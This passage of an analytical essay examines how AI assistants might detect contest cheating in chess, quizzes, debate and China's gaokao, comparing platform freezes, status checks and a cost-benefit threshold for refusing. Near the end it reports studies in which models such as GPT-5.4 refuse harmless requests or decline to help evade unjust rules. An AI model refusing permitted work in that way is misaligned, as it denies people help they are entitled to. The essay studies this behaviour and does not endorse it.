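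Finally, a question may match an event that is under way. In 2024 a high school student taking an entrance exam for Waseda University in Tokyo allegedly photographed the questions with smart glasses and posted them on the social network X, according to Stheadline's *严打AI出猫︱内地高考禁携手机智能眼镜入场 违规即取消各科成绩* (2026). A user answered them, later realized the student was cheating, and told the university. An assistant would also have struggled to recognize the questions as part of a live exam, because nobody outside the exam room had seen them.

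Questions about major chess tournaments are easier to match to a live game, since the moves appear online during play. But a match doesn't show that the user is competing, because thousands of honest spectators also want to understand the moves. A debate topic doesn't help distinguish live play from study because debaters across a country research it for months.

An apparent match with a live exam can also be false. 李 (2026), in *全国公安机关严查严打涉高考网络谣言*, reports that during China's university entrance exam in June 2026, police announced that they had punished someone for using AI to make a picture of a fake exam paper and posting it online. Anyone who showed that picture to an assistant would have seemed to be asking about a live exam.

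These signals are not independent, because a timed game against a bot can produce a running clock, positions at playing speed and requests for single moves all at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 people who send an assistant a series of positions, 20 are cheating, 30 are playing bots and 950 are studying. If all three signals appear in 80 percent of the first two groups and for only one of the people studying, an assistant that relied on them would flag 16 cheats and 25 honest users. A fourth signal that bot games also produce would hardly help, but the opponent's name might show whether the user is playing a person or a bot.

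### When the assistant can see the game page

An assistant that receives continuous images through screen-sharing can see the clock move and the game end. Razer's AVA and Microsoft's Gaming Copilot were built to receive such images. A browser agent is an assistant that can also operate web pages for its user. It takes a screenshot or reads the page's text and buttons, chooses an action such as a click, carries it out and looks at the page again.

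On a typical chess site, the game page contains enough to separate situations that look alike in a conversation.

| On the page | Her live game against a person | Her finished game | Someone else's live game | Her game against a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running clock | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Result | No | Yes | No | No |
| Button to resign | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Opponent | A person | A person or a bot | Not applicable | A bot |

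No single row is enough to identify live play. Both players and spectators can see a running clock, and a resign button can appear in games against people or bots. An agent that reads the whole page can usually tell all four situations apart without relying on what the user says.

A browser agent can also do more damage than a chat assistant, because it could play the moves itself. It could also harm an honest user by accident. If an agent researching the club player's opening turned on the engine in a position from her slow game, she could forfeit that game even though she never used the engine or saw its answer. A careful agent would check her games in progress before opening the analysis board.

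All of this depends on what the user chooses to share. A cheat can share a window that contains only the board, or leave the game on her laptop and photograph it with her phone. She can also edit the web page in her browser so that a game in progress appears to be over. Someone playing on a physical board has no game page to share.

Debate and quiz pages would be less informative. An online quizbowl match is mostly a video call, and an agent would have to work out whether the person reading aloud was a moderator or a teacher running a practice. At an in-person debate, a laptop might show only the student's notes and some search results, as it might during an evening of research.

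### The gaokao freezes

Chinese AI companies switched off the functions most useful for cheating during the 2025 and 2026 gaokao, China's national university entrance exam. This method requires no judgement about individual users. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for the exam in 2026. The gaokao differs from the contests described so far, but an assistant faces the same problem, because an exam question looks much like one from a practice paper.

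China's 2025 college entrance exam, the gaokao, ran from 7 to 10 June. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao kept it running but refused photos of test papers. DeepSeek told users that some functions were unavailable at certain hours, and *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (TMTPost, 2025) called DeepSeek's restrictions the strictest. On some platforms, the word "gaokao" or the name of an exam subject could be enough to trigger a refusal.

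The companies evidently expected users to deny cheating. TechSpot reported that when a user told Doubao a question had nothing to do with an exam, the chatbot repeated its refusal.

In late May 2026, reporters asked several companies what they planned for that year's gaokao. Doubao's customer service said it would disable photo-based problem solving but had not yet received formal notice, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Baidu said it had received no instruction to limit its model, Wenxin. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, expected all large models to have some limits.

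Chinese state television then checked with the platforms and said the plan would lock exam functions only during exam hours and leave ordinary conversation unaffected, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸高考6月7、8日舉行 多家AI平台涉及考試功能將「限時上鎖」* (2026). The main papers fell on 7 and 8 June, and some provinces continued until the 9th or 10th. Some homework tools for younger pupils also limited their answers. The main platforms closed essay writing and other functions, according to 申's *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (2026).

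Newspaper reporters 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested the block on the first morning of the gaokao. In *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑*, they describe sending Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam from outside a Shenzhen school at half past eight, shortly before the first paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed and would reopen after each paper. On a Huawei phone, it rejected the same screenshot as unacceptable without mentioning the exam. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the screenshot.

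The table compares the two years. Alibaba's Qwen app was called Tongyi in 2025, and Quark is another Alibaba app.

| Assistant | 2025, during exam hours | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Accepted landscape photos, refused exam questions | Refused the mock paper |
| Yuanbao | Suspended photo recognition | Refused the mock paper |
| Qwen | Closed photo-based problem solving, recognised other images | Refused the mock paper |
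| DeepSeek | Restricted exam-related questions | Refused the mock paper |
| Kimi | Refused every image | Not in the reporters' test |
| Quark | Closed question answering, kept image recognition | Not in the reporters' test |

Blocking the reporters' request was a false positive, since a mock paper is study material and they were not taking the exam. The companies chose to accept such errors. Blocking anything that resembles an exam question avoids the need to identify who is asking, but it also blocks people who are only practising.

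The test also used only one screenshot from one kind of contest, so it doesn't show how these assistants would respond to a position from a live chess game or a clue from a quiz in progress. A similar test for chess could send the same position with no context, with a finished result, and with a running clock, then compare the answers. It would also need to include honest requests, because an assistant that refused all three would seem good at spotting live play even though it was useless for study.

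### What the freezes cost and whether they worked

Exam candidates probably lost the least from the shutdown. Xinhua describes Wang Yuxin, a final-year student in Tianjin, who photographs questions she got wrong and has an AI tool explain them and write similar ones. She would have been in the exam while the function was off, and on Doubao she could have used it again after each paper. A pupil in the year below who studied the same way would have lost it for those hours despite having no exam to cheat in.

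University students made most of the complaints in 2025, according to TMTPost, because many had final exams the same week as the gaokao. One popular post called them the gaokao's real victims. The following year, 世界新聞網's *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026) reported that students and office workers worried about losing tools they used every day, and that some parents thought the restrictions excessive when exam halls already had signal jammers and metal detectors. How much people lost also depended on how the restrictions were designed. During the 2025 exam, someone who wanted to identify a plant from a photo could have used Qwen but not Kimi.

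There is little evidence that the freezes prevented any cheating. According to TMTPost, there were no publicly reported cases of AI cheating in the gaokao as of June 2025, and according to 世界新聞網, there were still none as of May 2026. If there were no known cases before the freezes either, the lack of cases afterward doesn't show that the freezes reduced cheating.

Exam security also changed in 2026, when several cities introduced AI systems that watched candidates for odd movements, along with security gates that could better detect smart glasses, according to 世界新聞網's *發呆都能記錄 高考AI防弊 考生：連偷看天花板也不敢* (2026). If cheating fell that year, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the chatbots contributed.

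A determined cheat could also get around the lock. TMTPost pointed out that foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude could still answer gaokao questions. An accomplice could have run an openly released model on a home computer, where no company could switch it off. NTU's commentary *It’s time our exams caught up with the future* (2025) described the 2025 freeze as "less about plugging genuine loopholes" in the system.

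Xie Yongjiang, who directs an internet governance research centre at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, defended the restrictions. He argued that AI could greatly magnify the harm from even a tiny gap in exam security, according to 聯合新聞網. This is a reasonable argument for a second barrier, since such gaps do occur. The student at Waseda got questions out of the room, and a university in Hubei caught a student using smart glasses in a statistics exam in January 2026, as Stheadline reports. The freeze may have stopped people who would have used only the app already on their phone. That benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and the main argument for the freeze is that it has few drawbacks.

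### Why a timetable helps

The lock causes little disruption because the gaokao is short and its dates are public. TechSpot describes it as a nine-hour exam over three days. Even if the provinces' different timetables doubled the hours the lock had to cover, it would apply for only about 0.2 percent of the year. The companies can also roughly recognise the material, since it covers school subjects and is formatted as an exam paper.

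Online chess has no such window. Chess.com hosts 20 million games a day, so if the average game lasts ten minutes, about 140,000 are in progress at any moment. A freeze that covered all of them would never end, so it would block the study that the contests allow.

Blocking by date works little better for the other contests. A freeze on LearnedLeague's match days would block ordinary factual questions for more than a quarter of the year, and quizbowl sets stay in use for months. LearnedLeague's supervised championship has a fixed timetable, but an AI company is unlikely to inconvenience millions of users for so few players.

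A world championship chess game is closer to the gaokao, because its schedule is public and its moves appear online. An assistant could refuse to discuss the current position until the game ended and still answer other chess questions. Spectators would lose the most, since many of them watch with an engine's evaluation beside the board. The refusal would barely hinder an accomplice, who could run Stockfish instead.

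Companies may also agree to a freeze more readily when a government wants one. China's education ministry, internet regulator and police met in April 2026 to plan the exam's security and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating, according to Asiae's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). NTU called the 2025 restrictions voluntary, but a company that ignored such an appeal would be taking an obvious risk. No chess site or quiz league could put that kind of pressure on every large AI company in a country.

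### Asking the contest platform

A chess site has a record of which accounts are playing, so an assistant could run a status check with the site. The player would first link her chess account to the assistant. When she asked about a position, the assistant would query the site, which would return a yes or no on whether she was in live play.

The answer would have to arrive within a second or two to be useful. It would also have to include the rules of the game she was playing, since a correspondence game and a game against a bot don't allow the same help. The two companies would also need to decide what the assistant should do when the site is down. If it refused all chess questions, nobody could use it to study chess during an outage.

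Lichess already has a public interface that lets any program check whether a named account is playing. An assistant would still need its user's account name, and nothing requires it to check before answering.

Apple's *使用 iPad 和 Mac 进行学生评估* describes an assessment mode for school exams. The testing app locks the iPad or Mac, keeps the student out of other apps, restricts functions such as dictionary look-ups and messages, and returns the device to normal afterwards. Because the testing app starts the lock, no assistant has to guess what the student is doing. A chess or quiz site could use a similar mode for online championships, though it would still need cameras to catch a second device.

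Second accounts are the main weakness of a status check. A cheat can link an account she never plays on and use another for her games, or link none. A status check can therefore give strong evidence that she is playing, but it can't rule out that she is playing elsewhere. Assistants could require everyone asking for chess help to link an account, but this would shut out coaches, parents and people who play only on a physical board, and it wouldn't stop anyone from opening a second account.

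Status checks also handle slow games badly, even worse than the Lichess lock does. An assistant that refused whenever a player's status was "playing" would lock a correspondence player out of all chess study, not just one position.

This check would also reduce the player's privacy. The site would learn when she consulted an assistant about chess, and the assistant's provider would learn when she played. Either record could embarrass an employee who plays at work, and some records would be about children, since many chess players are children. The site could limit the exposure by reporting only whether she is playing now and keeping no record of the request.

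Asking about the position may be better than asking about the player. The assistant could send the site a position without the player's name, and the site would report whether that position was on the board in any of its games in progress. GTO Wizard's public check works in a similar way. Nobody would have to link an account, so a second account would give a cheat no advantage. A player with a long correspondence game could study everything except the positions in it.

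Such a check should skip the opening, where positions from honest preparation often also occur in live games. Later in the game, a matching position would usually identify a single game, though the person asking could be a spectator. Unless the site also matched positions a move or two away, a cheat could avoid the check by asking about a position one move ahead, as she can with Lichess's lock. The assistant would have to ask every large site, and none of them could check for a game played on a physical board.

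## When an assistant should help, ask, wait or refuse

An assistant often can't tell whether a player is in live play, so it may help a cheat or refuse an honest player. If it helps a cheat, her opponent may lose rating points or prize money, and players who never faced her may finish lower in the standings. The organisers may then spend weeks on an investigation, and honest players who do unusually well come under more suspicion.

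Refusing an honest user denies them help and may make them feel accused of cheating. The user may not even be a competitor. A coach might want the position for a lesson, an arbiter might be looking into a complaint, and a commentator might have thirty seconds to explain a move to viewers. An assistant that refuses whenever a game is in progress would refuse the commentator too.

### The threshold for refusing

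Refusing one honest user usually does much less harm than helping one cheat, but an assistant has far more honest users than cheats. To compare these harms, let p be the chance that a request comes from live play in a contest that bans the help. Let C be the harm of helping a cheat, H the harm of refusing an honest user, and r the chance that a refusal prevents the cheating instead of sending the player to another tool.

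If the assistant helps, the expected harm is pC. If it refuses, a cheat still finds help elsewhere with chance 1 − r, and an honest user loses H. Refusal is therefore better when

pC > p(1 − r)C + (1 − p)H,

which simplifies to prC > (1 − p)H, and then to

p > H / (H + rC).

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its assistant Claude should behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. The example below applies this to a chess position, with invented numbers.

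Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people (2 percent) are cheating in live play, and a signal, such as a plea for a move within ten seconds, appears in messages from 12 of them (60 percent) and from about 29 of the other 980 (3 percent). Cheats are then 20 times as likely as the others to send it. But only 12 of the 41 people who send it are cheating, so p is about 29 percent. Most of the people it picks out are honest, as often happens when a chess federation tests for a rare offence.

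If H is 1 and C is 5, helping one cheat is as bad as refusing five honest people. Of the 41 people, 12 are cheats, or 29 percent. If a refusal always prevents the cheating, r is 1 and the threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent, so the assistant should refuse. If a refusal prevents it only one time in ten, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 67 percent, so the assistant should help. Refusing all 41 people does 29 units of harm to the honest ones and prevents 12 × 5 × r = 60r units of harm from cheating, so the two are equal when r is about one half.

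The table gives the threshold for other values, with H still at 1.

| Harm of helping a cheat (C) | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 33% |

C might be near 1 for a friendly game and 20 or more for a prize final. Every threshold in the table is above 2 percent, so with these values an assistant that sees no sign of live play should help.

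C and H have no natural unit, so people will disagree about how large they are. Two people who agree on both can still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a refusal stops most cheats and the other thinks it stops hardly any.

### Whether a refusal stops the cheating

In chess, r is probably very low. Stockfish is free and runs on a phone, so an assistant's refusal delays a cheater by perhaps a minute.

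Refusing to give a bare move matters less to both the cheat and the honest player when either can get one from Stockfish. If free engines cut both H and r to a tenth of their values, the threshold would still be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17 percent. But Stockfish doesn't explain why a move works, which a student often wants to know and a cheat doesn't need. Refusing to explain a position therefore harms an honest student a lot and barely hinders a cheat.

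A debater has fewer alternatives to an assistant. With three minutes of prep time, she can find articles with a search engine, but she still has to turn them into a speech. An assistant can write the whole speech, so if it refuses, she is more likely to have to write it herself.

How much a player needs an AI assistant to cheat in a quiz depends on how much time the player has to answer. A LearnedLeague player has about a day, and an ordinary search will answer most of the questions. A quizbowl player has no time to type a search, so an assistant that listens to the clues may be the only tool that works.

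Other companies' decisions also affect r. If one assistant refuses to write a debater's rebuttal, she can paste the same request into another. Each developer can therefore reason that refusing alone achieves nothing, even if refusing together would prevent a lot of cheating. The Chinese companies that restricted their assistants during the gaokao partly avoided this problem by acting at the same time, though foreign models still worked.

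One could object that r shouldn't count at all, because it is wrong to knowingly help a cheat even if somebody else would. Anthropic takes a middle position. It tells Claude to give a possible harm less weight if the information is freely available, but it also says that Claude shouldn't readily give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even to a user who could find them elsewhere.

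In the clearest cases the objection makes little difference. Suppose a player says she is in a rated game against a person, and p rises to 99 percent. With C at 5, refusal is better as long as it prevents the cheating more than 0.2 percent of the time. It probably does, even with free engines everywhere, because some people who ask are only half decided about cheating.

### Asking, hinting and waiting

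Besides helping fully or refusing, an assistant can ask whether play is live, teach the idea without giving the answer, or offer to review the game afterwards. The table compares these options for three requests.

| Request | Ask whether play is live | Teach only the idea | Offer a review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best move in a position at move 25 | Quick for an honest player | Still outside assistance if the game is live | Costs little if the game ends today |
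| A reply to an opponent's argument | Also requires asking what the tournament allows | May suit rules that allow research | Too late for this round, useful for the next |
| The answer to a quiz clue | Quick for an honest player | The hint may give away the answer | Costs little once the answers are out |

Asking a question does little harm, but it is only worthwhile when there is a reason to ask. Suppose that having to answer does an honest person 0.05 units of harm, a twentieth of the harm of a refusal. Asking the 41 people who showed the signal then does the honest ones about 1.5 units of harm in total. Stopping one cheat prevents 5 units, so asking is worthwhile if it stops more than about one in forty of the cheats among them. Asking all 1,000 people would do the honest ones 49 units of harm, so it would have to stop about half of the 20 cheats to be worthwhile. OpenAI's *Model Spec*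 (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, likewise recommends "avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions".

"Are you playing in this game now, or helping someone who is?" is a better question than "Is this game still going on?", because a commentator would have to answer yes to the second even if she is neither playing nor helping a player. If the user says yes to the better question, the assistant may still need to ask whether the contest allows the help.

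A determined cheat will lie if asked, so a "no" should barely change the assistant's estimate. If 90 percent of cheats and 99 percent of honest people say no, p falls only from 29 to 27 percent.

The benefit comes from the cheats who don't lie. A beginner may not realise that the ban covers a chatbot, and a tempted player may be willing to paste in a position but not to lie about it. Only about one in forty has to stop. (This, too, depends on the invented numbers, but the cost of asking is low enough to leave some room for error.)

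Anthropic argues that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm. If the organisers later see the conversation, a player's false answer to the assistant would be good evidence that she knew the help was forbidden.

If p was already above the threshold, it usually stays there after a bare "no". The assistant could then ask for the complete game with its result. An honest player reviewing a game usually has this, and it helps the assistant give her better advice. A cheat would have to invent the rest of the game while her clock was running. Some cheats would do that and others would use Stockfish instead, but the request takes an honest player very little effort.

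Teaching the idea without giving the move is a poor compromise in live play. If an assistant says "Look at your checks," a chess player learns that there is probably something to find, and a strong player may need nothing more. In a quiz, a hint can be as good as the answer. If a player asks who wrote about "dead capital" and the assistant says only that he was a Peruvian economist, it has given her most of the easiest clue in the tossup.

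Hints are much more useful in study. The club players in Poulidis's experiment who couldn't get the best move on demand learned more than those who could. A student who wants to improve may be better off with a hint, even if nobody suspects her of cheating. A coach or an arbiter may need the full answer.

Hints also work fairly well in debate, where the National Speech & Debate Association lets students use AI to find ideas and sources. An assistant could point out that an opponent's argument depends on the cost of grid upgrades, suggest where to look for evidence, and leave the speech to the debater. CEESA bans using AI to generate responses during a live debate, so a tournament with its rule would probably not allow even these hints.

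Offering to wait keeps most of the benefit of refusal and harms honest users less. If waiting harms an honest player only a tenth as much as a refusal, the threshold for waiting at r = 0.1 is 17 percent instead of 67 percent. In the chess example, the assistant should therefore wait even though it shouldn't refuse. But a commentator can't wait until the game is over, and a correspondence player might have to wait a year. For an unreleased quizbowl set, the assistant would wait until the organisers declare the set clear.

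An assistant that suspects a player of cheating should not deliberately give her a weak move without telling her. Anthropic rules this out because Claude should not pass off a worse answer as its best. It would also be bad for contests, since an honest player the assistant wrongly suspected would study the weak move and might play it in a tournament.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

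OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and to refuse only when its rules require it. For example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. If a thief poses as a shopkeeper to get the list, OpenAI regards that as misuse by the person and can take action against their account.

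Similarly, a chess player's description of what she is doing can change the response. Chess is even harder because most players just send the position, whereas the shopkeeper gives a reason for asking.

OpenAI also says that its models should not give detailed steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people. It is unclear whether using an engine in a casual online game would count. Cheating for prize money is more likely to count, since the opponent loses money. When a user asks for forbidden help toward a legitimate goal, the model should decline and suggest an alternative. In OpenAI's example, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model offers help with an appeal. The equivalent for a player in a live game would be an offer to review the game afterward.

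These passages come from the October 2025 edition, which OpenAI revised in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the guidance on good faith, but both revisions included small edits that OpenAI did not describe.

Anthropic asks Claude to weigh several things, including how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the people affected consented, and whether Claude causes the harm directly. An opponent in a rated game that bans engines hasn't consented to play against one. Cheating does harm that opponent, but the harm is usually modest and often reversible, since a site can restore rating points. Because the harm is fairly small and Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe, Claude should generally give an ambiguous request the benefit of the doubt.

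A user's stated intention can turn a request Claude should help with into one it should refuse. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife to a user who simply asks, but refuse a user who says he wants the knife to kill his sister. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he says he was joking. By the same reasoning, if a player says she is in a rated game, is refused help, and then says the game ended yesterday, Claude doesn't have to take her word for it.

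None of these examples involves a contest, so applying them to one requires some interpretation. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

Under the documents, companies that build training sites on these models can also restrict what the models do for users. In OpenAI's example, a maths tutor instructed to offer only hints should keep doing so even when a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. A chess school could similarly instruct a model to withhold moves until a student has tried one. Anthropic also lets companies relax a default by turning off Claude's usual balance on controversial topics for debate practice, where a student may need a one-sided opponent.

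### How often models refuse needlessly

Recent studies of needless refusal mostly concern subjects other than contest training, but they suggest where assistants are likely to make mistakes. Models rarely refuse ordinary questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, four commercial models refused between 0 and 0.44 percent of questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent.

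GPT-5.4 behaved very differently when a request involved breaking a rule. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to help write test cases in which a user wanted to get round a rule that was unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or had a good reason to break a sound one. The rule-makers included schools, clubs, governments and employers. Across 18 versions of various models, 75.4 percent of responses did not help. The GPT-5.4 versions helped only 8 to 11 percent of the time. The models often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined.

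The models were much better at declining to help people break sound rules, which they did about 96 percent of the time. Grok 4, the model that helped most often with evading bad rules, also helped with a third of requests to evade sound ones. So it was more permissive in general, and not especially good at telling the rules apart.

Most fair-play bans are sound in this sense. Players choose to enter, and each gives up outside help because the opponent does too. An assistant is more likely to err by assuming a ban that doesn't exist, for example in a game under the correspondence federation's rules. Pattison and colleagues did not test that, but if contest requests follow the pattern they found, mentioning a rule could make a refusal more likely. An assistant might then refuse a student who says she is preparing for a tournament tomorrow that bans engines, but give a move to a cheat who pastes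 in only the position.

*TenetBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring both errors, helping with a request that should be refused and refusing one that is harmless. This Russian test pairs each of 279 requests that would breach a code of professional ethics with a similar request that would not. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 breaches and only 7 of the harmless requests. No model refused more than 8 (2.9 percent) of the harmless ones.

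If an assistant were this accurate about contests, and 20 of 1,000 users were cheating, it would refuse about 13 of the cheats and 25 of the 980 honest users, so about two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. The real figures would probably be worse, because the paired requests in *TenetBench* differ in their wording, whereas a cheat and a student can send exactly the same position.

The studies disagree about whether a model that refuses more bad requests must also refuse more good ones. In *TenetBench* the two kinds of refusal rose together, and Pattison and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32 models that found a strong link. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation among 21 openly released models. On one benchmark, these models refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless requests. The model that refused the most harmless requests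 still gave harmful answers to 11.70 percent of the toxic prompts, while a version of Qwen 2.5 kept both rates below 1 percent.

Many of those models are small and old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The comparison still shows that a company can't assume its assistant prevents more cheating just because it refuses more chess questions. To find out, the company would have to test the assistant on both honest requests and requests to cheat.

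### Who should enforce the ban

An assistant has good reason to leave the enforcement of fair play to the organisers. They know the rules and who is playing, and they can examine a whole game and hear an appeal. An assistant usually has only the user's account. OpenAI says its models must not pursue the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic says Claude is not the last line of defence against misuse.

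OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a broader reason for restraint. If OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Making an assistant for hundreds of millions of people gives a company no special authority to decide how a debate league should treat AI research.

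These are good reasons for an assistant not to investigate players or report them to a chess site. A mistaken report could cost an honest player her account, and the assistant couldn't correct it. They are weaker reasons for an assistant to give a move to someone who has just said she is in a rated game. Declining doesn't punish her, and it doesn't require the developer to invent a rule, since she accepted the contest's rules when she entered.

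An assistant that knows a game is in progress and that the contest bans its help should decline and offer to review the game later. If it knows only that the game is in progress, it should ask about the rules. This policy mostly catches people who are honest enough to mention the game, and regular cheats will soon learn not to. That doesn't justify knowingly helping those who do mention it, but organisers must keep their own checks as strict as before.

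Some contests have changed their rules to allow machines. The correspondence chess federation allows engines, and QANTA's quiz tournaments put computers on every team. Both produce interesting competition, but they test something different from a contest without machines. Others would say that more contests should change their rules, because a ban that nobody can enforce at home rewards the people who break it. But most people who play a ten-minute chess game online don't want to relay moves between two engines, and a partly enforced ban still gives them many games without engines.

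Some organisers could make an assistant's decision easier by writing clearer rules. The National Speech & Debate Association hasn't settled whether a debater may have AI write her next speech during a round, so no assistant can apply its rule reliably. A tournament could say that during a round, students may use AI to find sources but not to write any part of a speech. If a debater pasted that rule into her request, the assistant could follow it by finding articles for her and leaving her to write the rebuttal.
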